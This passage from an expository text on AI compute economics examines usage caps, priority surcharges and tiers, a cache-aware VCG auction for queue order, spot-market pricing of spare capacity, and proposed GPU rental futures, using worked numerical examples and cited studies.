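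Companies also adjust limits as capacity changes. Anthropic reduced usage limits at peak hours in spring 2026, when its servers could not keep up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In May, after a deal for more computing from SpaceX, Anthropic removed that reduction for individual subscribers to its coding tool and doubled the tool's five-hour limits. In August, OpenAI reimposed five-hour limits on ChatGPT Plus subscribers to help manage its computing resources, according to Gangwar's *Bad news* (2026).

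How much this matters depends on which jobs a limit turns away. Suppose the congested service is free, c = 1, and the provider turns away half of all applicants at random. Users with values above 1/3 apply, and the load is 1/3, the same as under the best toll. But welfare is only 0.111, lower than with no limit, because the jobs that run are on average no more valuable than those turned away.

A cap on each user's jobs works much better. If every user has many small jobs with values spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and may run only a third of them, each runs the most valuable third. Welfare is then 0.167, the same as under the best toll, and users keep all of it.

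The cap works this well only because the users are alike. Suppose half of them have jobs worth between 0 and 0.5. The best toll is then 0.25, which raises welfare from 0.095 under free access to 0.125. The best uniform cap raises it only to about 0.102, a quarter of the possible gain. Under that cap, users with the more valuable jobs would pay up to 0.45 to run one more, and the others only 0.09. A provider can reduce this gap by selling larger allowances for higher fees, as in the menus of token budgets discussed earlier, or by charging for use beyond the allowance.

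A profit-seeking seller might also prefer caps. In *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services*, Zhong (2025) considers customers who differ in urgency, so that an answer at time t is worth e^(−rt) to a customer with urgency r. The seller can produce information only at a limited rate but can design the service freely, even offering each customer a different version. The seller earns the most by giving everyone the same undistorted service and selling different caps on how long they may use it. Patient customers buy large caps, usually at a lower price per unit, while urgent ones buy small caps because a late answer is worth little to them. In one numerical example, selling caps earns about 0.2 per customer, eight times as much as selling a guaranteed delivery time.

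Zhong's result explains why plans with the same underlying model might have different limits, but it answers only part of the objection. In the theory, each customer's service runs at a fixed rate regardless of how many others are using it, so there is no congestion that would explain why a company tightens limits at peak hours. Zhong also notes that heavy users often buy large plans because of the volume or value of their work, which the urgency model leaves out.

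A simpler explanation for changing limits is that capacity is slow to adjust and demand is hard to forecast. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for 10-fold growth but had seen about 80-fold growth in revenue and usage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. A provider needs to know F to set a price that produces a target load, but a limit can hold the load down even if the provider has misjudged demand. In the simulated surge on the GPU cloud, no permitted price could have cleared the backlog with two GPUs, but a cap on submissions could have.

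A provider can also change the price indirectly by changing a usage limit. When OpenAI combined its allowances for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reported on 1 December 2026 that users could reach the limit up to 40 per cent faster. For a subscriber who pays the same fee and always uses the full allowance, that amounts to a price increase of up to 40 per cent per unit of use, while someone who never reaches the limit pays no more than before.

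Providers may rely more on posted prices to manage congestion in future. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* said that AI companies preferred usage limits for now, so that everyone could use the service, but that prices would eventually rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also predicted higher prices for tokens from large models. It estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, but called its estimates highly uncertain. It also expected many everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models.

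## Selling priority through tiers and auctions

A single price determines which jobs run, but not their order. One job may be for someone waiting at a screen and another for a company that needs a report by morning. AI providers handle this difference in urgency mainly by charging a fixed surcharge for faster service. An auction like the bidding queue described earlier could sort users more finely, but they would have to decide how much to bid.

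### What providers charge for speed

The table shows the main surcharges in late 2026, with prices per million input and output tokens. The figures come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Fast mode*, xAI's *Key Information*, Google's *Priority inference* and Mistral's *Priority Tier*.

| Provider and tier | Standard price | Faster tier | Multiple of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
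| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast mode | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | $8 / $40 | $24 / $120 | 3, rising to 6 in March 2027 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 |
| xAI, Priority Processing | varies by model | varies by model | 2 |
| Google, Priority | varies by model | varies by model | 1.75 to 2 |
| Mistral, Priority Tier | varies by model | varies by model | 1.75 |

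These tiers sell different things. Google and xAI sell a better place in the queue. Anthropic's fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second but does little to shorten the wait for the first one. OpenAI's tier offers faster and steadier output, although it was called Priority processing until July 2026. Moving one user up the queue moves others back, whereas faster output takes more hardware per user.

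Agreeing to pay the surcharge doesn't guarantee faster service. Google moves priority requests that exceed its limits to the standard tier and charges the standard rate for them. By default, it also limits a customer's priority traffic to 0.3 times their standard limit, so customers can't send everything as priority.

Surcharges have also varied widely. In early 2026, Anthropic's first fast mode cost six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

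### What a few tiers lose

In the bidding queue with uniform values, gross value per user was 1/3 with perfect sorting and 1/4 in random order. Suppose the provider offers two tiers, serves the upper one first and orders users within each tier at random. If the half of users with the highest values buy the upper tier, they outrank 75 per cent of the queue on average, and the rest outrank 25 per cent. Moving up a tier is worth 0.25 to a user with a value of 0.5, so a surcharge of 0.25 produces this split. Gross value per user rises to 0.3125, and the two tiers achieve 75 per cent of the gain that perfect sorting offers over random order.

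With k equal tiers, the share of the gain achieved is 1 − 1/k². The remaining loss comes from random order within each tier, which ignores the differences between its users. This loss shrinks with the square of the tier's width.

The size of the upper tier matters as much as the number of tiers. Buying upper-tier priority improves a user's average rank by 1/2, however many others buy it. If 90 per cent of users do, they outrank 55 per cent of the queue on average, and everyone else outranks 5 per cent. Each purchase harms other users by a total of half the average value in the population. The best surcharge equals this harm, so only users with above-average values should buy. With uniform values, a surcharge of 0.45 would attract only the top tenth of users and achieve 27 per cent of the possible gain.

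This rule matters more when a few users have very high values. The table compares uniform values with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of users with values above v is v^(−1.5) for v ≥ 1.

| Tiers | Gain achieved, uniform values | Gain achieved, Pareto values |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal tiers | 75% | 59% |
| Two tiers, divided at the average value | 75% | 77% |
| Three equal tiers | 89% | 76% |
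| Four equal tiers | 94% | 83% |
| Ten equal tiers | 99% | 95% |

Equal tiers do worse when values are skewed because they mix the few very urgent users with many ordinary ones. Dividing the population at the average value puts only 19 per cent of users in the upper tier, and these two tiers do slightly better than three equal ones. Perfect ordering also raises gross value more when values are skewed, by half instead of a third.

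### An auction that keeps similar prompts together

Harris and colleagues replace tiers with bids. The provider collects waiting requests into a batch, and users bid how much moving a request from the back of the batch to the front is worth to them. A request's *fractional priority*, the finite version of rank, is the number of requests behind it divided by n − 1, where n is the size of the batch.

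The order in which a language model serves prompts affects how much it must compute, a complication that ordinary queues lack. While reading a prompt, the model stores intermediate results in a *key-value cache*, and it can reuse them for another prompt that begins with the same text. Memory is limited, so a provider that jumps between unrelated prompts has to discard results and compute them again. Harris and colleagues therefore allow only orders that keep prompts with a shared opening together. Among those orders, total value is highest when the provider serves groups in order of average bid and applies the same rule to subgroups within each group.

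Suppose two requests about the same document bid 8 and 0, and an unrelated request bids 5. The pair's average bid is 4, so the unrelated request goes first. Requests receive priorities of 1, 1/2 and 0 in the order they are served, so the total value is 5 + 8 × 1/2 = 9. Serving strictly by bid would produce 10.5 but separate the pair. The best order that keeps groups together always produces at least half the value of the best order overall. Reversing an order that keeps groups together also keeps them together, and each request's priorities in the two orders add up to 1. The better of the two therefore produces at least half the sum of all values, and no order can produce more than that sum.

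Payments follow the VCG rule introduced earlier. In the example, the unrelated request pays 4 because it pushes the user who bid 8 back by half the queue. VCG guarantees that honest bids are best when prompts are fixed, but users can also change their prompts. The user who bid 8 gets the middle place for free, a net gain of 4. By altering the opening words to leave the group, that user would go first, pay 2.5 and net 5.5, minus any loss from giving up the cached text.

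Harris and colleagues tested the auction on one Nvidia H100 chip with a 32-billion-parameter model and a queue of 1,024 requests. They drew simulated honest bids from a Pareto distribution with the same exponent as in the table. Compared with an order that keeps groups together but ignores bids, the auction raised total value by 12 to 18.6 per cent when values were independent, and by up to 100 per cent when they were not. Cache use and the average wait for the first token barely changed. Sorting strictly by bid created more value but made that wait 2.4 times as long for coding agents and 12 times as long for a workload with long shared articles.

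The auction achieved about 80 per cent of the total value of strict sorting, or roughly a third of the possible gain over an order that ignores bids. When all the prompts fitted in memory, keeping groups together saved nothing and reduced the total value by 20 per cent. The auction's advantage also depended on batch size. In one workload, it was 12 per cent with all 1,024 requests in a single batch but only 1 per cent with batches of 32.

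The experiments don't test the most relevant alternative, the two or three tiers that providers already sell. A provider could keep groups together within each of two tiers, which would split each group at most once. That might preserve most of the cache reuse and much of the gain from priority.

### Bidding in one batch after another

Users who send requests all day usually have a budget, and bidding the full value of each request could exhaust it by noon. Harris and colleagues designed a bidding agent that scales down all of a user's values by the same factor, bidding v/(1 + μ) for a request worth v. With μ = 0.5, for example, it bids 0.4 for a request worth 0.6. The agent raises μ after a batch that costs more than the target and lowers it after one that costs less. If conditions in each batch are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent's total shortfall relative to the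 best bids in hindsight grows only in proportion to √T over T batches, so the average shortfall per batch approaches zero.

If every agent scales bids by the same factor, the order doesn't change. If the factors differ, a user with a tight budget can fall behind someone with more money and a less urgent request. Harris and colleagues prove that if the factors of competing groups differ by at most a ratio of κ, the auction still achieves at least 1/κ of the best possible value. In simulations of 60 batches, pacing reduced welfare by about 10 per cent on average, which would cancel more than half of the auction's 12 to 18.6 per cent advantage.

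Even users without budgets may have reasons to bid dishonestly over time. A large buyer can overbid to raise its rivals' payments, which uses up their budgets and weakens later competition. This is not worthwhile for a small user, who has almost no effect on anyone's budget. Users can also choose when to submit, but the auction treats the requests in each batch as fixed. If the provider uses past bids to set future prices, users also have a reason to hide high values.

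Collusion is a problem even in a single batch. If two users value the front place at 0.8 and 0.6, the first user normally pays 0.6 for it. If the second user agrees to bid zero, the first pays nothing, and they can share the saving. Harris and colleagues leave the design of a collusion-proof auction to future work.

### From places in the queue to minutes

The rank model treats every place in the queue as equally valuable. This is reasonable for a single batch processed at a steady rate, because moving up one place saves about the same amount of time anywhere in the queue. It is less reasonable when jobs arrive continuously, because new urgent jobs keep overtaking those at the back.

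In *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026) trace bidding for priority in queues to Kleinrock (1967), in whose model customers go ahead of everyone who bids less. Lui (1985) derived the equilibrium bids, and Afèche and Mendelson (2004) studied auctions that maximise welfare or revenue under more general delay costs. Glazer and Hassin's *Stable Priority Purchasing in Queues* (1986) also studies customers buying priority.

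Suppose jobs arrive at random, take a minute of processing on average, and keep the machine busy a share ρ of the time. The machine interrupts a job when one with higher priority arrives. Elmachtoub and colleagues give waiting-time formulas for two priority classes. Dividing the classes ever more finely gives the average time from arrival to completion for a job that outranks a share q of the others:

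1/(1 − ρ(1 − q))² minutes.

If the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, a job takes an average of 1 minute at the front of the priority order, 3.3 minutes in the middle and 100 minutes at the back. If jobs are served in order of arrival, each takes 10 minutes on average. Almost all the benefit of priority therefore comes from not being near the back.

This also changes the bids. If the cost of a minute's delay, θ, is uniform between 0 and 1, the method used for the bidding queue gives

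b(θ) = ρθ²/[(1 − ρ)(1 − ρ + ρθ)²].

At ρ = 0.9, the median user bids 83 per cent of the highest bid, compared with 25 per cent in the rank model. An analyst who used the rank model to infer values from these bids would conclude that most users were in a similar hurry.

Two equal tiers now achieve only 63 per cent of the gain from perfect sorting. The new best division puts about 76 per cent of jobs in the upper tier and achieves 79 per cent. A busy provider whose users' delay costs are spread evenly should therefore offer a small, slow, cheap tier instead of a small fast one. If a few users have much higher delay costs than the rest, that favours a smaller fast tier again.

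Selling priority can also make every user worse off. Suppose a minute of delay costs each user 0.5 and the surcharge for priority is 10. If nobody else buys priority, a user who buys it saves 9 minutes, worth only 4.5, so nobody buys. But if everyone else buys it, a user who doesn't waits 100 minutes instead of 10, which costs 45, far more than the surcharge. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, all users pay 10 and still wait 10 minutes on average, because they all have the same priority.

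### What it costs to produce tokens faster

A provider can also sell speed by giving each user a larger share of a machine. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models this approach. A machine processes several requests at once, and a larger batch spreads the machine's cost over more users but slows them all down. For illustration, suppose a batch of B requests takes 10 + B milliseconds to produce one token for each request. Reducing the batch from 40 requests to 4 makes each user's output 3.6 times as fast and each token 2.8 times as expensive. Reducing it from 4 to 1 makes the output only 1.3 times as fast but each token 3.1 times as expensive. The cost of extra speed therefore rises steeply near the hardware's limit.

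Buyers in the model have three private characteristics: willingness to pay w, number of tasks s, and time preference γ. A task with x input tokens and y output tokens is worth

w xᵃyᵇ(L_max − L)^γ,

where L is the delay, L_max is the longest delay the buyer can tolerate, and a and b measure the returns to tokens. The last factor rewards *latency slack*, the time left before the deadline. A higher γ means that the buyer loses value faster as the slack shrinks.

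McDougall and Sankaralingam use two tiers of hardware to reduce these three dimensions to one. If better hardware raises quality more for impatient buyers than for patient ones, the seller can set prices at which each group prefers the tier intended for it. The seller then only has to screen buyers by willingness to pay within each tier. Because cost is proportional to the number of tasks, the best price per task is the same for large and small buyers, which fits the flat per-token prices that developers pay.

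The theorem establishes such prices for each willingness to pay on its own, but a single posted surcharge may not separate patient from impatient users when their willingness to pay differs. Suppose an upgrade raises quality by 0.1 for a patient firm with w = 10 and by 0.4 for an impatient student with w = 1. The upgrade is worth 1 to the firm and 0.4 to the student, so the firm also buys at any surcharge the student would pay.

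In numerical tests calibrated to Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200, buyers separated as predicted in 83 per cent of 105 configurations. Two tiers earned 26 to 66 per cent more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were a large part of a request's value. One tier was enough when requests were worth far more than they cost to serve and the B200 was faster at only a slightly higher cost, because the B200 then suited everyone. These figures depend on assumed preferences, and the model leaves out queueing, so it explains differences in output speed better than differences in waiting time.

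### Choosing how long to work on a job

Providers can also shorten the queue by doing less work on each job. Reasoning models can spend more or less time on a problem, and Elmachtoub and colleagues call the average time spent on a job its *service depth*. More depth produces a better answer but makes everyone further back in the queue wait longer. They model one machine serving customers who differ in θ, the cost of a minute's delay.

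Once depths are set, the machine should first serve the jobs with the smallest ratio of depth to θ. This can put patient customers ahead of impatient ones. Suppose an extra minute of depth is always worth 2, delay costs impatient customers 0.7 a minute and patient ones 0.6, and patient customers vastly outnumber impatient ones. A planner who knows each customer's type gives patient customers short jobs and serves them first. The few impatient customers wait longer but receive much deeper service. Welfare approaches 0.469, compared with 0.409 under the best policy that serves impatient customers first.

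No menu of prices can achieve this result if customers choose for themselves. For any two options, if the patient customers prefer the faster one at its price, the impatient customers prefer it even more. The best menu therefore gives impatient customers the shorter wait. When value is proportional to depth, as in this example, the best menu achieves at least 75 per cent of the welfare that the planner achieves.

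The conflict disappears if delay costs vary continuously and the provider can choose a different depth for each customer. The best plan then gives more impatient customers shallower service and higher priority, and the provider can implement this plan through prices. In a case study using results from a coding agent at five levels of reasoning effort, the loss from letting customers choose reached 53.4 per cent with two customer types. Priority alone did as well as the joint design when the machine was less busy, but choosing depths individually became important near capacity. A provider with a fast tier should therefore also let users lower the reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its coding tool recommends combining fast mode with lower effort for simple tasks.

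### Choosing between tiers and an auction

An auction produces slightly more welfare than well-designed tiers. With uniform values, perfect sorting creates about 7 per cent more gross value than two equal tiers. The advantage grows when conditions change, because users adjust their bids while a posted surcharge stays fixed. If all values double during a busy hour and the surcharge stays at 0.25, three quarters of users buy the upper tier, and the tiers' share of the gain from perfect sorting falls from 75 to 56 per cent. A provider could recover most of this loss by doubling the surcharge at busy times, without running an auction.

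Tiers are also simpler to use. A user only has to decide whether faster service is worth a known surcharge, though they may not know how much faster it will be. In an auction, even an honest bidder has to put a value on every request. Software can do this for a company that sends millions of requests, but an individual with an occasional question would gain little from automating it.

Bills are more predictable with tiers than with auctions, because a user can estimate them by multiplying the expected number of tokens by a posted price. An auction payment depends on other people's bids, though under VCG it never exceeds the user's own bid. A budget agent can fix total spending, but then the speed of service becomes uncertain. Speed can also be uncertain with tiers, since providers may move excess requests to the standard queue.

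Users with little money have reason to be wary of both tiers and auctions, since a low bid may reflect a small budget rather than a job that can wait. In the rank model with uniform values, a user with a value of 0.2 nets 0.10 in a free random queue, 0.05 with two equal tiers and 0.02 in the auction. If the provider keeps the revenue, no user does better in the auction than with these two tiers. The auction creates more value, but the provider's income rises by more than the increase in value, from 0.125 to 0.167 per user.

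A provider could protect poorer users by sharing the revenue equally, as in the earlier example, or by giving everyone the same small allowance of priority requests. Subscriptions now tend to give priority to customers who pay more. Anthropic, for example, includes priority access at busy times in its Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, but not in its Free or Pro plans. For a service with many individual users, two or three tiers with a surcharge that follows demand seem better than an auction. Auctions make more sense for companies whose software sends many requests of very different urgency, especially if no single buyer is large enough to influence the others' bids.

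## Pricing spare capacity in spot markets

Spot markets offer a discount to users who can wait, unlike priority tiers, which charge extra for faster service. Providers build enough capacity for their busiest hours, so many machines stand idle at other times. A provider can sell this spare capacity cheaply if it keeps the right to interrupt the work when demand returns. Buyers must decide when a price is low enough, and the provider must decide whether the extra sales make up for the revenue lost when full-price customers switch.

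### What a small buyer should bid

Suppose a buyer has a one-hour job that can wait. The spot price is drawn independently each hour from a uniform distribution between $0.50 and $1.50. The buyer bids b, and the job runs in the first hour when the price is at most b. The buyer pays the spot price, not the bid. Each hour of waiting costs the buyer $0.10.

A small buyer has no effect on prices, so all they need to know about the other buyers is the CDF of prices, here F(b) = b − 0.5. This is also the share of hours in which the job can run, so the average wait is 1/F(b) − 1 hours. The average price paid is halfway between $0.50 and b. The expected total cost is therefore

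(0.5 + b)/2 + 0.1(1/F(b) − 1).

The buyer's total cost is lowest at a bid of about $0.95, which lets the job run in 45 per cent of hours. The machine then costs about $0.724 and waiting costs about $0.124, for a total of about $0.85. Running the job at once would cost $1.00 on average.

The best bid equals the cost of turning down an hour, which is $0.10 for waiting plus the $0.85 that the buyer can then expect to pay. For any CDF, this reasoning gives

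∫₀ᵇ F(p) dp = w,

where w is the hourly cost of waiting. The left side is the average amount by which the next price will be below b, counted as zero if it is above b.

This condition depends only on the part of F below the bid, so the average price is a poor guide to the best bid. If the most expensive tenth of hours cost $10 instead of $1.40 to $1.50, running immediately would cost $1.86 on average, but the patient buyer would bid and pay the same as before. If the price were always $1.00, the average would be the same as in the first example, but waiting would save nothing.

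A longer job has the same best bid if the buyer can pause and resume it at no cost, because each hour of work is then a separate purchase. In practice, interruptions often waste work. *How to Bid the Cloud* (Zheng et al., 2015) studies bids for Amazon's spot machines and accounts for the time jobs need to recover. If a long job in the example loses 15 minutes of work each time it resumes, the best bid rises to about $1.12 and each hour of useful work costs $0.96, so most of the saving disappears.

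Deadlines also raise bids. If the one-hour job must start within four hours, the best bids are about $0.98, $1.02 and $1.10 in the first three hours, and in the last hour the buyer has to accept any price.

As in the phone-app auction, F must be consistent with the bids it leads to, and here it also depends on the number of spare machines. If many more buyers start waiting for the cheapest hours, those hours become more expensive, and bids based on last month's prices will be too low.

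### From auctions to smoothed prices

Amazon began auctioning its spare machines, called spot instances, in 2009. According to *History of Spot Instances* by Rackspace, which now runs spot auctions itself, Amazon ended bidding in 2017. It switched to prices that it adjusts gradually, in line with longer-term supply and demand.

Even in the auction years, open bidding may not always have set the price. *Fixed and Market Pricing for Cloud Services* (Abhishek, Kash and Key, 2012) discusses an analysis of past prices by Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, which suggests that Amazon used a changing *reserve price*, a minimum below which it would not sell. Abhishek and colleagues add that a changing supply of spare machines could produce the same pattern.

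Who sets the price does not affect the buyer in the example, as long as F stays the same. But it matters to an analyst who wants to infer buyers' values from spot prices, because a price chosen by the provider may not match anyone's bid.

Smoothing affects the buyer more. When prices move slowly, an expensive hour usually precedes another expensive hour, so the buyer gains less by waiting. Suppose the price stays the same from one hour to the next with probability s, and is otherwise a new draw from F. The buyer then waits an average of 1/(1 − s) hours for a new draw, and should therefore act as if waiting cost w/(1 − s) an hour. If the price stays the same half the time, the highest price worth accepting rises from $0.95 to $1.13, and the expected cost rises from $0.85 to $0.93. If it stays the same 80 per cent of the time, the buyer should run the job at once, whatever the price.

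Google introduced its interruptible machines at a fixed discount and never auctioned them, which spares customers the effort of bidding. *Why are prices fixed?*, a University of Zurich abstract for a talk on markets such as cloud computing, lists this effort among the hidden drawbacks of spot pricing.

### Whether a spot market pays

Suppose a provider has 60 business customers who value an hour of computing at $1.00 and 40 students who value it at $0.40. At a fixed price of $1.00, the provider earns $60 from the businesses. A spot market at $0.40 would bring in another $16 from the students. But every business that switched to it would pay $0.60 less, so the provider would earn less than it would without the spot market if more than 26 switched.

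Abhishek and colleagues argue that a provider usually loses more revenue from customers switching to the spot market than it gains from new sales. In their model, users differ in the value of their job and in their cost of waiting. The fixed-price service always has a machine free. The spot market has a limited number of machines, gives them to the highest bidders and interrupts a job when a higher bid arrives. In equilibrium, users with a waiting cost below some cut-off choose the spot market. A user at the cut-off would get top priority there and pay the same as the fixed price, while more patient users wait longer and pay less.

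Users can be grouped by the value of their jobs. If some members of every group pay the fixed price, closing the spot market raises revenue, because the spot users in each group have lower waiting costs than those members and would also have paid the fixed price without a spot market. The proof does not cover markets in which some groups never pay the fixed price. Abhishek and colleagues simulated 100 randomly generated markets, including some of this kind, and the fixed price alone earned more in all of them.

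In a market designed to favour spot sales, one group of jobs was urgent and worth 10 each, while the other was patient and worth less. Adding a spot market raised revenue only when the patient jobs were worth between about 3.1 and 3.8 each. At 3.5, revenue rose from 25.0 to 26.6. A menu of fixed prices, with longer artificial delays at the lower prices, could earn more than 33.

*Cloud Pricing* (Dierks and Seuken, 2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion, giving a condition under which adding a spot market to a fixed-price service raises the provider's profit and benefits some users without making any worse off. In a 2021 summary of the paper, Seuken wrote that a provider can typically achieve this.

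Much of the disagreement arises because the papers compare different quantities. Abhishek and colleagues compare revenue and leave out the cost of machines. Dierks and Seuken compare profit, for a provider that must keep some machines idle for maintenance or for customers with long-term contracts. Suppose a customer who pays $1.00 an hour switches to an idle machine and pays $0.95. Revenue falls by $0.05. But if a regular machine costs the provider $0.40 an hour, and interruptions on idle machines cost it $0.10, profit rises by $0.25 once the provider needs one fewer regular machine.

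The provider can also limit its revenue loss by offering few spot machines. Dierks and Seuken prove that the average spot payment gets arbitrarily close to the fixed price if the provider offers few enough of them.

Abhishek and colleagues assume that an interrupted user loses only time, and acknowledge that their result can reverse if users with valuable jobs lose more than time. If each business in the example lost at least $0.60 worth of work by using the spot market, none would gain by switching to it, and the provider would keep the full $16 from the students.

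Idle AI chips are expensive, which strengthens the case for selling their spare time on a spot market. But an interrupted inference request is often easy to run again, which weakens the case, because full-price customers can switch to the spot market without losing much. A provider may also have reasons to run a spot market beyond immediate revenue. Abhishek and colleagues suggest that Amazon's may have attracted new customers and helped Amazon learn which jobs it could interrupt in an emergency.

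### When half price is right

AI providers mostly sell spare capacity at a fixed discount. *Batch* services complete requests within a day, and *flex* tiers may be slow or unavailable at busy times. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) reports that on one large platform at the end of October 2026, the median batch and flex prices were each half the standard price of the same model from the same provider.

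Zhu's model offers a possible explanation. Let P be the standard price, which buys immediate, interactive service. Suppose that the values patient users place on a token are uniform between 0 and P, since nobody would pay more than P for slower service. At a spot price p, a share 1 − p/P of these users buy. If a spot token costs the provider k, the profit per potential token is

(p − k)(1 − p/P),

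which is highest at

p = (P + k)/2.

The best spot price is therefore midway between the interactive price P and the cost of capacity k. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, k is little more than the cost of electricity, and the best price is close to half of P. If machines are scarce, k also includes the profit the provider could make by using them for other work. The table shows the results for P = 1.

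| Cost of capacity, k | Best spot price | Profit at the best price | Profit at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The loss from charging half price grows with the square of the gap between that price and the optimal price, so a fixed discount does little harm until capacity becomes scarce.

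As Zhu acknowledges, the figure of one half depends on assuming a uniform distribution. For idle machines and P = 1, the best price is about 0.58 if F(v) = v² and 0.44 if F(v) = √v. Providers may also just prefer round numbers. The observed discounts are therefore consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it.

The lowest sensible price for interactive service also depends on the cost k. Fast output requires small batches, which produce fewer tokens per machine. In Zhu's example, one copy of a medium-sized model can produce about 4,170 interactive tokens or 6,290 spot tokens a second. Each interactive token displaces about 1.5 spot tokens, so its price should be at least 1.5 times k.

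For work that can wait, the relevant k is the lowest cost of capacity before the deadline, plus any cost of waiting. A job submitted at the evening peak can therefore be cheap if the provider may run it at midnight. In one of Zhu's calculations, the day's highest spot price is 78% of the interactive price for jobs with a 15-minute deadline, 68% with a one-hour deadline and 53% with a four-hour deadline. This may be why batch services, which have one-day deadlines, can charge a fixed price.

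Spot sales also make it cheaper to hold spare machines for surges in interactive demand, because those machines earn money in quiet periods. Zhu calculates that, without spot sales, a profit-maximising provider should accept being short of interactive capacity 5.8 to 7.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model. If spot work covers half the cost of a machine, the figure falls to between 3.0 and 4.0 per cent.

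### A simulated week of changing prices

Zhu tested these ideas on a simulated provider with 512 AI chips and three models. The simulation covered a week in 15-minute steps, and Zhu repeated it with 20 random versions of demand. The daily pattern of interactive demand came from a real marketplace, where the busiest hour had 2.6 times the volume of the quietest. Spot jobs had to finish within two hours. On Wednesday, a product launch doubled interactive demand for the largest model for several hours. On Friday, the grid operator limited the provider's power to 62 per cent of the usual maximum for two hours.

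The baseline policy charges half price for spot work, never moves chips between models and limits how much spot work it accepts. The most flexible policy revises prices and chip allocation every 15 minutes, using forecasts for the next four hours.

| Policy | Profit for the week | Gain over baseline | Interactive tokens served at promised speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half price, fixed allocation | $344,100 | – | 99.75% |
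| Changing prices only | $353,400 | 2.7% | 99.75% |
| Changing allocation only | $361,900 | 5.2% | 99.98% |
| Both | $369,800 | 7.4% | 99.99% |
| Both, with perfect forecasts | $371,800 | 8.0% | 100.00% |

Moving chips contributed more than changing prices, mainly because of the two unusual events. On launch day, the combined policy gained 38.4 per cent by moving chips to the overloaded model. Higher spot prices alone could not relieve that shortage, because the model's interactive users needed more copies of it. On the five ordinary days, the combined policy gained only 2.5 per cent, nearly all of it from prices. A provider with few emergencies can expect a gain closer to 2.5 per cent than to 7.4 per cent.

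The size of the gain also depends on the assumption that the provider loses five times the price of every interactive token it fails to serve. Avoided penalties account for $13,300 of the $25,600 gain in the simulation.

Spot buyers' surplus, the value of their work minus what they paid, also rose, by 6.5 per cent, because the provider served more of their work, although their average wait rose from 11 to 15 minutes. Varying the price does not always increase buyers' surplus. Suppose P = 1 and there is room for only 30 per cent of potential spot demand. A price of 0.7 fills the capacity and leaves buyers with a surplus of 0.045 per potential token. A price of 0.5, with the excess demand turned away at random, leaves them with 0.075, though the work that runs is less valuable on average.

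A real provider would face a harder problem, because the simulated buyers have the linear demand curve that the pricing program assumes and do not time their submissions to get a better price. Buyers who followed the bidding rule derived earlier would delay jobs until cheaper hours, so a provider that raised its peak price would also change demand later in the day.

### A public price for GPU time

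Buyers and providers often have no public price to compare with their own. Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that two companies can pay very different rates to rent the same Nvidia chips without knowing it. The data firm Silicon Data publishes indices of these rates, and CME Group, which runs exchanges for oil and other commodities, plans to offer *futures* based on the indices, which are contracts that let traders fix a price in advance. If the index ends above that price, the seller pays the buyer the difference, and if it ends below, the buyer pays the seller.

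CME planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. In August, the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked for comments on such contracts, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). CME's Terrence Duffy questioned the long review, since the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer (2026) in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*. CME missed its planned date because it could not get approval in time, according to Campbell in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. On 29 October, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. No reports of CME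 trading the contracts had appeared by early December.

Each contract would cover a month's rent of one H100 or one B200 chip. Suppose an AI developer will need 100 H100s for a month of 730 hours, and buys 100 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index rises to $3.00, the contracts pay the developer $36,500. This exactly offsets the higher rent if the developer's supplier has also raised its price from $2.50 to $3.00. If the supplier now charges $3.30, the developer still pays $2.80 an hour after the gain on the contracts. A data-centre owner could sell the same contracts to protect itself against falling rents.

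Futures would not change the best spot bid. The payment on a futures contract is the same whether or not the developer runs a job in a particular hour, so it doesn't affect the choice between running now and waiting. An index of monthly rents also can't replace F, because the saving from waiting comes from price differences between hours. An index would be more useful to a provider that could rent out its spare chips, since the going rent would set a minimum for k.

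Futures prices for computing may also behave differently from those for oil. A trader can store oil and sell it later, which ties its futures price to the current price plus the cost of storage. Nobody can store an idle hour on a chip, so the futures price would depend more on forecasts of demand and new supply. Xing (2026) points out in *AI Token Futures Market* that electricity has successful futures markets despite the same limitation.

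Xing also proposes futures on AI tokens. In simulations of a surge in demand, these contracts reduced the volatility of companies' computing costs by 62 to 78 per cent. Such contracts need a standard token, but Xing reports that providers' prices for tokens of equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold. A company would get much less protection if its supplier's price did not follow the standard token's price.

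## Markets with many small sellers of computing

In most of the models so far, one provider sets the price or runs the auction. Computing can also come from thousands of small sellers, such as owners of spare graphics chips, none of whom can move the market alone. The same method then applies to sellers instead of buyers, with each seller responding to the distribution of rivals' prices or output.

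### Showing each job two servers

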